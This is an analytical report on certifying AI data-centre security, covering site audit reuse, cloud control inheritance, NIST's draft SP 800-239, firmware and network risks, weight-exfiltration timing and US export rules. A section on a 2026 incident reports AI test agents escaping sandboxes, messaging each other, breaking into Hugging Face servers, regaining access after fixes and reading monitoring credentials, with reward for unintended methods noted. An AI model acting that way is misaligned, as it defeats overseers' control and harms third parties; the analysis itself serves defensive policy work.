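A site certificate is too short to show another laboratory what it can reuse. European bodies therefore exchange a Site Technical Audit Report (STAR), a site audit report that later evaluations can reuse. SOGIS's *Site Technical Audit Report template* (2018) requires a STAR even when the site already has a certificate, though the laboratory can refer to the Site Security Target (SST) and certification report instead of repeating their contents.

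The auditors name the standard and the version of the MSSR they used, the date of the visit and the life-cycle phases they covered. For each service at the site, they describe its inputs, its outputs and the other systems it depends on. They also list the areas involved, so that a later evaluator can tell whether the physical layout has changed.

The list of problems may be the most useful part for a new customer. It records which non-conformities are open and which are closed, and any exceptions to the MSSR with the reasons for them. The auditors must also specify any checks the next laboratory has to make before reusing the findings, such as confirming that a new storage room has opened with the promised alarm.

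ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, carries this approach into EUCC with its *Star Methodology*, published in a final first version in December 2025. ENISA intends STARs to support reuse across similar products and between laboratories and certifiers, and it recommends a common template.

An AI company would have trouble using STARs directly. SOGIS restricts them to people who need to know at the site's developer or sponsor, the laboratories and the certification bodies. A company that buys accelerators outside a Common Criteria evaluation is in none of these groups. It could read the certificate and perhaps the public SST without learning that the auditors had left a problem open. An AI scheme that relied on fab audits would need to give buyers, or their assessors, at least the open findings and the required checks.

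### Data centres in TrustCB's scheme

TrustCB announced a site certification scheme on 28 November 2025. TrustCB says the STARs it produces will be reusable in public and private schemes. The TrustCB scheme's scope includes fabs, design centres, software development sites, test facilities and data centres.

The scheme covers data centres only if they help to design, make or maintain chips, operating systems or applications intended for evaluation under the Common Criteria or EUCC. A data centre that stores a chip company's design files or builds the firmware for a security processor would fit. One that trains or runs AI models would fit no better than it does under BSI's procedure.

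Even so, TrustCB's scheme offers a possible first step. The computers that build and sign an accelerator's firmware could be in a certified data centre, and evaluators could use its STAR alongside those of the fab and the packaging plant. This would cover an important part of the supply chain without requiring evaluators to treat a trained model as a product.

### GSMA's single scheme for SIM suppliers

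The mobile industry has avoided much of the recognition problem by using one scheme. The GSMA, the trade association of mobile network operators, runs a Security Accreditation Scheme for sites that produce SIM cards and embedded SIMs (eSIMs) or manage eSIM subscriptions remotely. It sets the requirements and arranges the audits. Operators in different countries can rely on the result, so a supplier does not have to ask each operator's national certification body to accept a foreign report.

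GSMA also certifies data-centre operations. A company that provides eSIM services can place its servers in a data centre that is already certified, and its auditors can then concentrate on what the company does there. This certification is closer to what an AI company would need than a fab certificate is, because it covers a site that runs a service.

The comparison is limited because mobile operators buy similar products from many of the same suppliers and broadly agree on what needs protection, chiefly subscribers' secret keys. AI companies use different accelerators and networks, and they may disagree about how much effort to put into protecting weights from a foreign intelligence agency. A shared scheme would first have to specify which attacker to defend against and which assets to protect. Otherwise, companies could accept the same certificate but rely on it for different things.

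### Inheritance and exclusion in data-centre audits

FedRAMP, the US government's programme for authorising cloud services, has a well-developed system for dividing one set of requirements among several companies. A software company that runs its service on an authorised cloud can inherit the controls that the cloud provider operates, such as guards and locks at the data centre. The two companies share other controls, so the provider may patch the underlying servers while the software company patches its own applications. The provider sets out the division in a responsibility matrix, so an assessor can see who has to do what.

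FedRAMP's system of inherited controls could be a useful model for AI sites because RAND's SL3 framework and the SL5 draft both adapt NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue FedRAMP uses. But a software company can inherit a control only for services inside the provider's authorised boundary. If the provider adds an accelerator cluster with its own management network, the old authorisation may not cover it. The software company's paperwork might still list every control as inherited, so the assessor has to compare the boundary with the machines in use.

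A company can include a subcontractor's controls in its SOC 2 report or exclude them under what accountants call the carve-out method. Many data-centre operators rent their buildings, so an operator might leave the landlord's doors, guards and generators out of its report. The report would then describe the controls that the operator expects the landlord to have, without testing them.

A customer also has to obtain the landlord's report and check that the two reports' periods overlap and that the landlord's covers the right building and the controls the operator assumed. The landlord may in turn exclude its security contractor from its report. A customer who reads only the operator's report could believe that an accountant had tested the guards when nobody had. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC/TS 18072:2025* (2025), a European specification for bodies that certify cloud services, also covers carve-outs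 and the controls that customers and subcontractors have to supply.

A company with many similar sites under one management system can usually have them certified together to ISO/IEC 27001, even though auditors visit only a sample of the sites each time. Auditors commonly start from the square root of the number of sites, so they might visit five out of 25. They are also expected to account for differences between sites and to visit those with significant risks.

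Sampling works reasonably well for checking central procedures, such as whether managers review access rights on schedule, but less well for finding a problem at one site. If one of the 25 sites has a broken alarm and the auditors choose five at random, they will miss it 80% of the time. A buyer who relies on one campus should ask whether that campus was in the sample, which the certificate alone may not show.

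ISO/IEC 27001 certificates have the advantage of international recognition. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF, 2023) describes a worldwide arrangement meant to let results from accredited certifiers be accepted everywhere, so a customer in another country can have some confidence in the certifier's competence. But the arrangement does not make up for a site the auditors did not visit.

### Why one campus says little about another

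If assessors examined Amazon and Anthropic's campus in New Carlisle and the companies then opened a second campus, some findings would carry over. If both sites used the same central system for staff accounts, the assessors might only need to confirm that the second site was connected to it correctly. They could also reuse their review of company-wide training, software signing and incident procedures.

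Most of the physical findings would not carry over. The second campus would have different walls, neighbours, delivery routes and guards, and perhaps a landlord. Police might take 20 minutes to arrive instead of five, so a barrier that was strong enough in Indiana could be too weak at the second campus.

Technical findings depend on a site's hardware. New Carlisle uses Amazon's Trainium chips, while a campus built around Nvidia's would have other firmware, management controllers and suppliers, so one site's list of approved software measurements would be useless at the other. Even sites with the same processors could differ if one received its servers a year later, with a new network card or a different maintenance contractor.

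Results depend just as much on a site's staff. A two-person rule works only if staff follow it, even on night shifts, and a new campus may rely on contractors who have never worked under one. Assessors could keep the same interview questions and tests, but they would have to use them again with the new campus's staff.

It makes sense to assess company-wide controls once and local controls at every campus. Assessors should also check that each campus uses the company-wide controls. Like the life-cycle check in Common Criteria splicing, this shows whether the parts fit together.

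### Whether reuse is worth the risk

BSI hopes that the savings from reuse will encourage more companies to use the Common Criteria. If four designers use the same six sites and each arranges its own audits, the sites host 24 audits, compared with six under full reuse. Fewer visits also mean fewer outsiders in cleanrooms and design offices. Staff would spend less time assembling the same records for different auditors, and may have more time to fix the problems auditors find.

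Reusing results may be the only realistic way to certify large systems. The European Cyber Security Organisation (ECSO, 2022) argues that cloud systems and connected factories have become so complex that they can only be certified as a whole by assembling certified components. An AI data centre, with its many suppliers and layers of software, seems to fit that description. TrustCB, a certifier, says in *Results reuse from 3rd party Certification Bodies* that reuse saves effort, but warns that it must be carefully controlled to keep certification decisions credible.

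One reason for caution in reusing results is that findings about a network go out of date faster than findings about a concrete wall, but a certificate sets the same expiry date for both. Assessors could reuse findings about construction for longer and ask for recent records on accounts, firmware and suppliers. This would preserve much of the saving from reuse, because they would not have to measure the walls again.

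Reuse also removes second chances to catch a mistake. If one audit has a 60% chance of finding a particular weakness, two independent audits would have an 84% chance. The real gain would be smaller, because auditors who use the same checklist tend to miss the same things. Some of that gain would be lost if the second laboratory simply accepted the first one's report, and every designer that relied on the report would share any error in it.

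A mismatch between the threats a scheme covers and those a site faces is harder to deal with, because newer evidence does not help. A fab that met the Joint Interpretation Library's minimum requirements last week could still be unprepared for an attacker who wants to stop production to delay a rival's accelerators. Someone assessing that risk can reuse the findings about physical access, photomasks and staff, but has to examine spare capacity and recovery from the beginning.

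## What a certified data centre leaves unchecked inside

Audit findings about walls, doors and guards are the safest to reuse because these change slowly. But an intruder on another continent could break into the computers inside over the network and copy a model without setting off an alarm at the fence. A certificate that covers only the building could still be accurate while this happens.

### NIST's inventory of the computing environment

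NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239) lists what needs protecting inside an AI data centre. NIST published it on 27 July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. The draft compares AI data centres with high-performance computing (HPC) systems, the supercomputers that scientists use for simulations, because much of the design of AI data centres is based on these older systems.

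NIST divides the computing environment into four zones. It does not assign every threat to a zone, so the last column of this table is approximate.

| Zone | What it contains | Main threats |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Logins for users and administrators, the gateway that receives requests for the models, machines that transfer data in and out | Stolen credentials, malicious prompts, mass queries that copy a model's abilities, floods of expensive requests |
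| Management | Job scheduling, server configuration, user identities, logs and monitoring | Compromised management controllers and firmware, misuse of administrators' powers |
| Computing | Accelerators, their memory and the fast networks between them | Escape from a virtual machine, data left in memory, attacks that alter a model in memory, chips that calculate wrongly without reporting an error |
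| Data storage | Training data, model weights and checkpoints | Theft, poisoned training data, altered models |

The draft leaves the site perimeter, the building, operational technology, the supply chain and personnel to a separate initiative. It still describes supply-chain and insider threats, because both can reach the computers, but does not cover how to vet a technician or inspect a delivery.

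A building certificate and a computing standard based on this draft would therefore complement each other, but would leave some risks uncovered. For example, when a technician replaces a server's network card, the guard has checked the badge, the employer has vetted the technician and the management software has recorded the new part, but someone still has to confirm that the card's firmware is the approved version.

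Nobody can yet certify a data centre against SP 800-239. It contains a threat analysis and basic recommendations, which NIST intends as groundwork for later guidelines. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also treats the building as one part of a larger problem, listing physical access as one of six layers of security, alongside others such as networks, software and models.

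### Management controllers and remote administrators

Almost every server in a large data centre contains a second, much smaller computer called a baseboard management controller (BMC). Administrators use it to remotely restart the server, read its temperature or install firmware. The BMC has its own network connection and works independently of the server's operating system.

Those features make a BMC valuable to an attacker. Someone who gets into the management network and takes over a BMC can change how the server starts and install altered firmware, which can remain even after the hard drive is replaced. NVIDIA, whose security researchers examined a widely used BMC firmware package, warns that a compromised BMC gives an attacker lasting control of every system it manages, and that this may be impossible to detect.

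An assessor who inspected the rack afterwards would find the right server behind a locked door, with its seals intact, because nobody had touched it. To find the problem, the assessor would have to compare the firmware with an approved copy without relying on data from the compromised controller.

The people with the most power over the servers may never enter the building. A remote engineer or a supplier's support desk may be able to change thousands of machines at once, while a technician on site can open only a few racks in a shift. Assessors who check only the badges and backgrounds of people on site would miss people with remote access, so they also need a list of administrator accounts, where each one can connect from, and evidence that somebody reviews the list.

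Some customers also have legitimate access to the firmware. In a "bare metal" rental, the customer gets a whole physical server without the operator's software running beneath their own. NIST warns that this control makes attacks on start-up firmware feasible. If the operator does not restore the firmware between rentals, the next customer could receive a server with firmware that the previous customer altered.

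### Accelerator traffic and checkpoints

The network that joins accelerators is called the fabric. The Foundation for American Innovation identified its lack of inspection points as a gap in existing standards. The gap exists partly because many fabrics use remote direct memory access, which lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving the second machine's operating system. This saves time when tens of thousands of accelerators work together, but security software running on the second machine may not detect the transfer.

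Software controls which accelerators can reach each other. On Nvidia's B300 servers, according to *The Serialized Bridge*, a program on the host divides the accelerators on the shared switches into groups of one, two, four or eight before a customer's system starts. That program runs outside the customer's protected area. If it were compromised or misconfigured, it might connect accelerators that were supposed to be separate, and the racks and cables would look the same.

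Some network fabrics also extend beyond a single site. NIST cites Microsoft, which connects data centres at different locations with dedicated fibre so that they can train one model together. NIST warns that attackers could target these links and intercept the traffic. A certificate for one campus would cover only part of a training run that continues in another state, possibly in a building that no assessor has visited.

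Each checkpoint saved during training is another copy of the model that a thief could steal. NIST reports that hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that one failed machine can halt a training run that has lasted weeks, so operators save the model often. A run that saved a checkpoint every hour for 30 days and kept them all would produce 720 copies.

In practice, operators delete most copies of a model or move them to cheaper storage. To locate the model, an assessor would have to trace the copies through local disks, shared file systems and object storage, where programs fetch files over the network with a credential. A locked storage room offers little protection against someone who has that credential, and it doesn't protect a copy that an engineer has moved to another company's cloud.

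### How long one terabyte takes to leave

Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. The time needed to send them out is:

time = 8 × size in bytes / speed in bits per second

At 10 gigabits per second, the transfer takes 800 seconds. The table shows how much longer it takes at lower speeds, ignoring the small amount of extra data that networks add.

| Outbound limit | Time to send one terabyte |
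|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | About 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | About 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | About 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | About 9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | About 93 days |

Copying the model out of the same building, with the same guards and cables, could take minutes or three months, and the difference may be a single number in a gateway's settings. A physical auditor can trace the fibre to the wall and photograph the gateway without learning that number.

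NIST notes that some high-security AI data centres can limit the speed of their gateways. The limit conflicts with the purpose of an AI data centre's data-transfer machines, which is to move large datasets in and out quickly. An operator might set a strict limit, raise it for a weekend so a customer can export data, and forget to lower it again.

The limit also has to apply to all outgoing connections combined. Ten connections limited to one megabit per second each would let the terabyte out in about nine days. If the management network had an unrestricted one-gigabit link to the outside, the thief could finish in just over two hours, regardless of the limit on the main gateway. A thief can also shrink the file by rounding the weights, for example from 16 bits each to four. That would cut the transfer to about 23 days at one megabit per second, though the stolen model would probably perform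 somewhat worse.

A slow connection protects the weights only if someone notices the theft in time. If a transfer takes 93 days, monitoring staff have 93 days to spot a steady stream of unexplained data. An auditor who came once every two years would probably arrive too late, since a one-megabit-per-second connection can carry almost eight terabytes between visits.

A physical audit can check more if a separate device enforces the limit, as the SL5 draft requires. The assessor could then check the device's model, wiring and seals, and measure the speed by sending test data through it.

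No speed limit fully protects against a distillation attack, in which the attacker copies the model's abilities by sending it many questions and training a cheaper model on the answers. The weights never leave the building, and the answers go out through the gateway that the operator built for them. NIST recommends logging requests and answers to detect this, but someone must then look for patterns across many customers' accounts.

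### Shared accelerators and tenants' software

Many AI data centres rent their machines to several customers, or tenants. To keep expensive accelerators busy, the operator may divide one among several tenants or pass it from tenant to tenant. If the operator does not clear the memory properly between jobs, the next tenant may be able to read what the last one left there. NIST cites research in which attackers disturbed an accelerator's memory and made a model much less accurate. Tenants could also attack each other indirectly, for example by running jobs that overload the shared power or cooling.

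The problem remains even with a single owner. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) describes a company that runs AI models on its own machines to keep its code away from outside providers. Code and requests from different departments still share accelerator memory and server logs. The system can also save work by reusing the processed opening of one request when it handles another. The company therefore separates departments with hardware partitions, network rules and a personal access token for each developer. An assessor who treated the company as one trusted user would have no reason to test these controls.

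NIST describes a three-way "Trust Dilemma" in such facilities. Tenants want to keep their data private, model owners want to protect their weights, and the operator has to protect the data centre from harmful code that a tenant might bring in. Measures that help one party can hinder another. Confidential computing, for example, prevents the operator from reading a tenant's memory, so the operator can't search it for malicious programs.

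A site assessment can cover little of the tenants' software, which includes thousands of programs that the operator neither wrote nor chose. A tenant can also install a vulnerable program or publish a password the day after the assessors leave. The operator can limit how far the damage spreads by separating tenants from one another, and an assessor can test that separation by trying to get from one test account into another.

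### What the landlord, operator, tenant and model owner each control

Up to four companies may share responsibility for one model in one building. Contracts vary in how they divide the work, but the table shows a plausible arrangement for four separate companies.

| Party | What it controls | What the others may wrongly assume |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | The building, guards, power and cooling | That the landlord also watches the servers |
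| Cloud operator | Servers, firmware, the fabric, the management network and the outbound gateway | That the operator checks what tenants run |
| Tenant | Its own accounts, programs, data and settings | That the tenant knows about every administrator with access to its machines |
| Model owner | The weights, the release of keys, and the conditions for using the model | That the owner knows where every checkpoint is |

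SP 800-239 does not settle how operators, tenants and model owners should divide responsibility for security. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* observes that NIST presents the responsibility as shared, but emphasises operators more when it discusses the measures. That emphasis is reasonable for firmware and the fabric, which only the operator can change, but less so for tenants' passwords and for checkpoints that a model owner has copied elsewhere.

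A certificate's scope statement can obscure the division. Suppose a landlord's certificate accurately states that it covers "physical access control, power and cooling for the data centre at 10 Example Road". If the cloud operator then advertises that its service runs in a "certified secure data centre", a model owner could easily assume that the certificate also covers the servers.

The outbound limit can leave a security gap even when every party does its job. The landlord supplies the fibre but does not control the speed. The operator sets the limit and raises it whenever a tenant submits the right form. The tenant submits the form to export a dataset, but the model owner's security plan still relies on the original limit of one megabit per second. A useful scope statement would name the party that sets the limit, and the assessor should ask who can change it and who is told when it changes.

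Some systems have no single site to certify. *Thomson* (2026) describes a platform for developing AI models that keeps its data preparation, file management and internal tools with a main cloud provider and rents accelerators from a specialised company. A separate cluster next to the main one runs tests in which models execute their own code. This cluster has no connection to the internet or to internal systems. A certificate for the accelerator company's building would not cover the platform-wide controls and would probably miss some copies of the model.

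Contracts can close some of these gaps. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 wanted stronger provisions on vendors' responsibilities and on who must report an incident to whom. A buyer could attach a list to the contract naming the one company responsible for each system, and ask the assessor to look for systems with no responsible company or more than one.

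### Drift between audits

Repairs, updates and new tenants gradually move a data centre away from the state that assessors approved, a problem known as drift.

If every hardware failure led to one repair, NIST's failure figures would imply 730 repairs in two years at a data centre with one failure a day, and about 17,500 at a data centre with one an hour. Two years is roughly the interval between evaluations at GlobalFoundries' Dresden plant. During any repair, a technician could fit the wrong part, leave a debugging port open or skip a firmware check.

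Audits also miss temporary mistakes. If a wrong setting lasts for 30 days and auditors check it on one random day every two years, they have about a 4% chance of catching it. Quarterly checks would raise the chance to about a third. Logs might reveal an old mistake, but only if the system recorded the setting and nobody altered the record.

NIST argues that AI systems change too quickly for audits that rely on snapshots, and calls for automated, real-time logging wherever the system handles data. It also proposes "verification by design", in which builders plan the monitoring and compliance checks from the start and the data centre reports the results continuously. A program could compare the limit on outbound data with the approved figure every minute, flag a new administrator account, or use attestation to check what a server loaded when it started.

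Automatic checks work well against drift in things that someone has thought to measure. A setting that stays wrong for 30 days under a biennial audit might stay wrong for a minute under automatic checks. The checks are less reliable when an attacker uses the system in a way nobody expected, and they achieve nothing if the people who receive an alert decide it can wait. OpenAI faced both problems in the summer of 2026.

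### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as running code, to complete a task. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had deliberately reduced the models' usual safeguards.

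The agents worked in sandboxes, virtual computers meant to limit what they could affect. OpenAI initially described the test environment as "highly isolated", with network access only through an internal service for installing software packages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents exploited that service to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. Some then searched other companies' systems for solutions to their test.

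Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. No human attacker directed them, and nobody had to enter a building at either company. A certificate for the data centre that housed the sandboxes could have stayed valid throughout, because the centre's fences, guards and mantraps had no bearing on what happened.

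The incident also tested continuous monitoring, since OpenAI had monitoring tools and staff on call. The first unauthorised message dates from 12 May, and an agent first reached the internet on 26 May. An internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a later security incident did not know how significant this activity was.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to the agents' messages. According to Axios, on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage of the package service. OpenAI's security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and the evaluations resumed. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents had regained internet access by 8 July, the same day the rebuild was completed.

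Monitoring eventually worked, but only 54 days after an agent first reached the internet. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to start shutting down the test runs, and by the next day investigators had connected the agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face, which the company had disclosed on 16 July. In 54 days, a connection limited to one megabit per second could carry about 580 gigabytes, more than half of the one-terabyte model in the earlier example.

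An auditor who visited every two years would probably have seen none of this. The monitoring tools produced useful warnings several weeks before anyone understood them, so an assessor should examine how staff respond to alerts as well as whether the alerts work. The assessor could trigger a realistic alert without notice and see who has the authority to stop a valuable test, and whether they use it.

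The monitoring system also needs protection. The agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors in OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An attacker with such credentials might cut off the tool's data or feed it false data, and a compliance dashboard that relied on the tool could continue to show no problems.

### Adding logical controls to the standard

Supporters of a new standard can reply that this is an argument only against certifying buildings alone. A standard for AI data centres can include logical controls, which are rules enforced by software and networks, such as who may log in and which connections are allowed. NIST has already done this for supercomputers. *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025) starts from the controls NIST recommends for moderate-impact systems and adapts 60 of them. RAND's SL3 framework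 and the SL5 draft also contain logical controls.

The reply is largely right, and the Hugging Face case supports it. If OpenAI had run its tests on a network with no internet connection, as the SL5 draft requires, and the separation had held, the agents could not have reached Hugging Face. They could still have attacked other machines on the same network, including some of OpenAI's own.

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) published more specific measures. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. It refers to AI as "super intelligence", a term that a recent executive order requires in official communications, as ExecutiveGov explains.

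Several of the practices would suit a certification standard because an assessor could test them. Companies should let agents connect only to destinations on an approved list, through a monitored gateway. They should look for ways agents could copy model weights or run a model unobserved. They should also assume that agents will find and exploit configuration mistakes, which is stricter than the usual assumption that a sandbox works until someone shows otherwise.

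The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the later practices, which address what went wrong in early July. Under these practices, a company should confirm that its monitors, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work before it restarts agents. It should also confirm that the new controls would have caught the original incident, for example by replaying it. The company should also attack its own monitors to find weaknesses and keep agents away from the logs.

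Assessing such controls would require more than a site visit. The assessors would need accounts on the system, permission to attack parts of it, and enough time to see several weeks of changes. They would try to send a large file through every exit, look for a test tenant's data in another tenant's memory, and compare firmware from a sample of servers with the approved versions. They would also need to return more often or receive the monitoring results between visits.

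Even this broader certificate would not cover some problems. The agents used flaws unknown to the software's makers, and an assessor cannot confirm that software is free of flaws nobody has discovered. Separating the systems into small parts limits the damage from unknown flaws but does not remove the flaws.

A security certificate also does not cover how a developer trains its model. OpenAI found that some agents were rewarded in training after using unintended methods to complete a task, which may have encouraged the behaviour. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (making a model act as its developers intend) as of security. An assessor checking firewalls and accounts would have no reason to read the reward rules, and might not know what to look for in them.

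The October practices reflect this difference in their definitions. An ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information, whereas the source of what the agencies call a "control incident" is an AI system that has taken significant actions nobody instructed it to take. These actions might involve hacking, but they could also be unauthorised payments or messages to outsiders. Actions that an attacker induces with a malicious prompt do not count as uninstructed.

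A model can also do harm without breaking any rule an assessor could test. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* notes that a technically secure system can still give incorrect answers or make unsafe decisions. NIST warns that defective chips sometimes pass the manufacturer's tests and then produce wrong results without an error message, which can spoil a model's training. Staff who found such errors might not know at first whether the cause was a bad chip, a bug or a saboteur.

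## Who would require, issue and rely on the certificates

A site certificate can reassure customers that a company protects what it holds, or reassure outsiders that the company isn't cheating them. Ordinary site certification is meant to do the first. GlobalFoundries and its customers both want to keep thieves out of the Dresden fab, so the plant has little reason to mislead its evaluators. The operator defines the site's boundary and lists the threats, and it can revise both if the site fails evaluation. This suits a company that wants to be secure, but it would make little sense in an inspection meant to catch the operator cheating.

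Export controls fall in between. An operator that wants American chips will gladly show officials its fences and guards, but the officials also worry that it might resell the chips or rent them to a barred customer. International agreements are the hardest case. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes that well-resourced states will try to defeat the checks. In that case, the data-centre company, its guards and its government could be working together against the inspectors.

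### Where demand could come from

NIST's draft analysis of AI data centres is voluntary for organisations outside government. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), points out that earlier NIST publications have nevertheless become contract requirements: federal acquisition rules and FedRAMP require SP 800-53, and some procurements require the supply-chain guide SP 800-161. A federal agency that rents AI computing could one day require its suppliers to follow NIST's finished guidelines, though this would affect only companies that sell to the government.

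Laws on frontier developers already require security, but not a site certificate. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure. A California law passed in 2025 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected such duties to tighten over time, from telling the government about a site's protections to meeting a fixed standard and admitting inspectors. The US duties that Belfield took as a starting point rested largely on an executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

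Customers can create demand for certificates without any law, as NXP did in Dresden. An AI developer that rents servers could ask its cloud operator for a certificate, though the operator may refuse while computing capacity is scarce. Insurers could also offer better terms to certified sites. They would probably find fires and power cuts easier to price than the theft of a model, because few thefts are known and the owner still has the original afterwards. They might therefore favour standards for reliable buildings over standards for protecting model weights.

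Export control has come closest to making independent site assessments compulsory.

### The US programme for foreign data centres

In October 2023, the United States began to require licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, partly because it feared that Chinese companies would obtain the chips there. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, offered an alternative in *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). A data centre that gained "validated end user" status could receive chips under a general authorisation, without a new licence for each sale.

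According to Silicon UK's *US Moves To Facilitate AI Chip Shipments To Middle East*, applicants had to disclose their current and potential customers, access restrictions and cybersecurity, and agree to inspections by US officials. The host government might also have to give assurances. The departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State reviewed each application. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the approval letter could set conditions, such as new physical and logical security or a ban on access by certain people. Two approved sites might therefore have met different requirements.

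The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 replaced this discretion with a detailed list, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*. Its main requirements for an approved company's data centres were:

- **Independent assessment.** Every year, an assessor recognised by FedRAMP had to attest that the data centres met a demanding set of SP 800-53 controls. The assessor needed experience of certifying a cloud provider at FedRAMP's "High" level.
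- **Buildings.** The core server areas could have no windows. The site needed either a round-the-clock patrol or a perimeter alarm with a 15-minute response.
- **Model weights.** The most advanced models had to be on devices that no other organisation used. The company had to limit how fast data could leave through every interface that gave access to the weights.
- **Staff.** People who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another country under a US arms embargo could not enter unescorted.
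- **Chips.** Twice a year, the company had to report how many chips each facility had, including those it had lost, damaged, moved or resold. It also needed a secure shipping plan and procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips.

Under an additional rule, any interface fast enough to transmit the weights within six months could offer only a narrow, well-defined service, such as answering questions. For a one-terabyte model, that speed is about half a megabit per second, so the rule would have applied to nearly every useful connection.

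The list served both purposes of a certificate. The guards, alarms and staff checks would have protected a willing operator from outsiders, while the chip counts and limits on resale would have protected the United States from the operator. To check the counts and resale limits, the bureau could demand five years of records and audit the facilities itself, in addition to relying on the FedRAMP assessor.

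None of this was put into practice. Hogan Lovells (2025) gives 15 May 2025 as the general compliance date and 15 January 2026 as the date for the baseline security duties. On 12 May 2025, the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and had told its officials not to enforce it, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The text remained in the regulations for another year and a half, so in August 2026 they still contained a security standard that the government did not intend to enforce.

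### What applies in late 2026

After abandoning the common standard, the United States went back to setting security conditions case by case. In November 2025 it approved chip sales to G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia, each for the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 processors. NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* reports that the approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but people familiar with the deals would not say what those requirements were.

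Khaleej Times' *US approves advanced AI chip sale to UAE company G42* (2025) reports that G42 would use its own compliance framework, approved under the Commerce Department's guidelines. Semafor's *How the UAE got the US to bless its AI ambitions* (2024) describes measures that helped G42 win an earlier approval. G42 removed parts with Chinese ties, even unplugged ones, from its older data centres and physically separated the computers from the cameras and cooling systems. It also hired US defence contractors to attack its defences. These measures resemble the requirements of a site standard, but a buyer cannot compare G42 with another operator without knowing what officials required or what the testers found.

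The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) allows officials to consider exports of certain chips to China case by case. The recipient has to show "sufficient security procedures", and an independent laboratory in the United States has to test the product. The laboratory checks the chip's performance, so its tests provide no evidence about the recipient's site. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) notes that recipients must also screen their own customers to stop unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

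The UAE rule of July 2026 approves companies instead of places. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) lists eight approved US companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 received approval for 270 days, after which they must become "U.S. companies" or apply again. Officials consider an applicant's compliance record, but an approved company does not need a certificate for each building.

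A further rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and removed the validated end-user programme for data centres, though the older general programme remains (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The new rule mainly concerns who uses the computers. Exporters need a licence if they know that a foreign data centre provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit applies to the combined computing power of linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting the work between sites.

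The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure based on a chip's speed and the length of the numbers it handles. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 processors would reach it, going by their published speed. A data centre that already provides this much must get a licence within 90 days of the rule's effective date, or by mid-February 2027.

Exporters must also obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre refuses or cannot supply enough information, the government presumes that the exporter knows about a prohibited use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Operators therefore have a strong reason to keep good customer records but no direct reason to obtain a site certificate. A site with excellent guards and firewalls could still rent its accelerators to a barred company through an intermediary.

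The November rule may also change. The bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the bureau has the legal authority for every part of the rule. The bureau previously advised that export rules do not cover the service of providing computing power. It also supported a bill to extend its powers, but the bill has not become law.

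Older export controls apply whatever happens to the new ones. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that exporters still need licences to send advanced chips to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. A company's ownership can therefore matter more to an export official than the condition of its data centre, and a site assessor would not normally investigate ownership.

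### Who could issue the certificates

An issuer needs enough independence to refuse a certificate and enough access to know when to refuse one. No existing kind of organisation is strong on both for AI data centres.

| Possible issuer | Existing example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| National agency | BSI in Germany, ANSSI in France | Does not depend on the operator for its survival | Foreign buyers may suspect political influence |
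| Private certifier | TrustCB | Can work across borders and add staff as demand grows | The operator usually pays and can choose a competitor |
| Intelligence service | Spain's CCN, which belongs to the national intelligence service | Knows how states attack and has cleared staff | May want access to the site or its secrets for itself |
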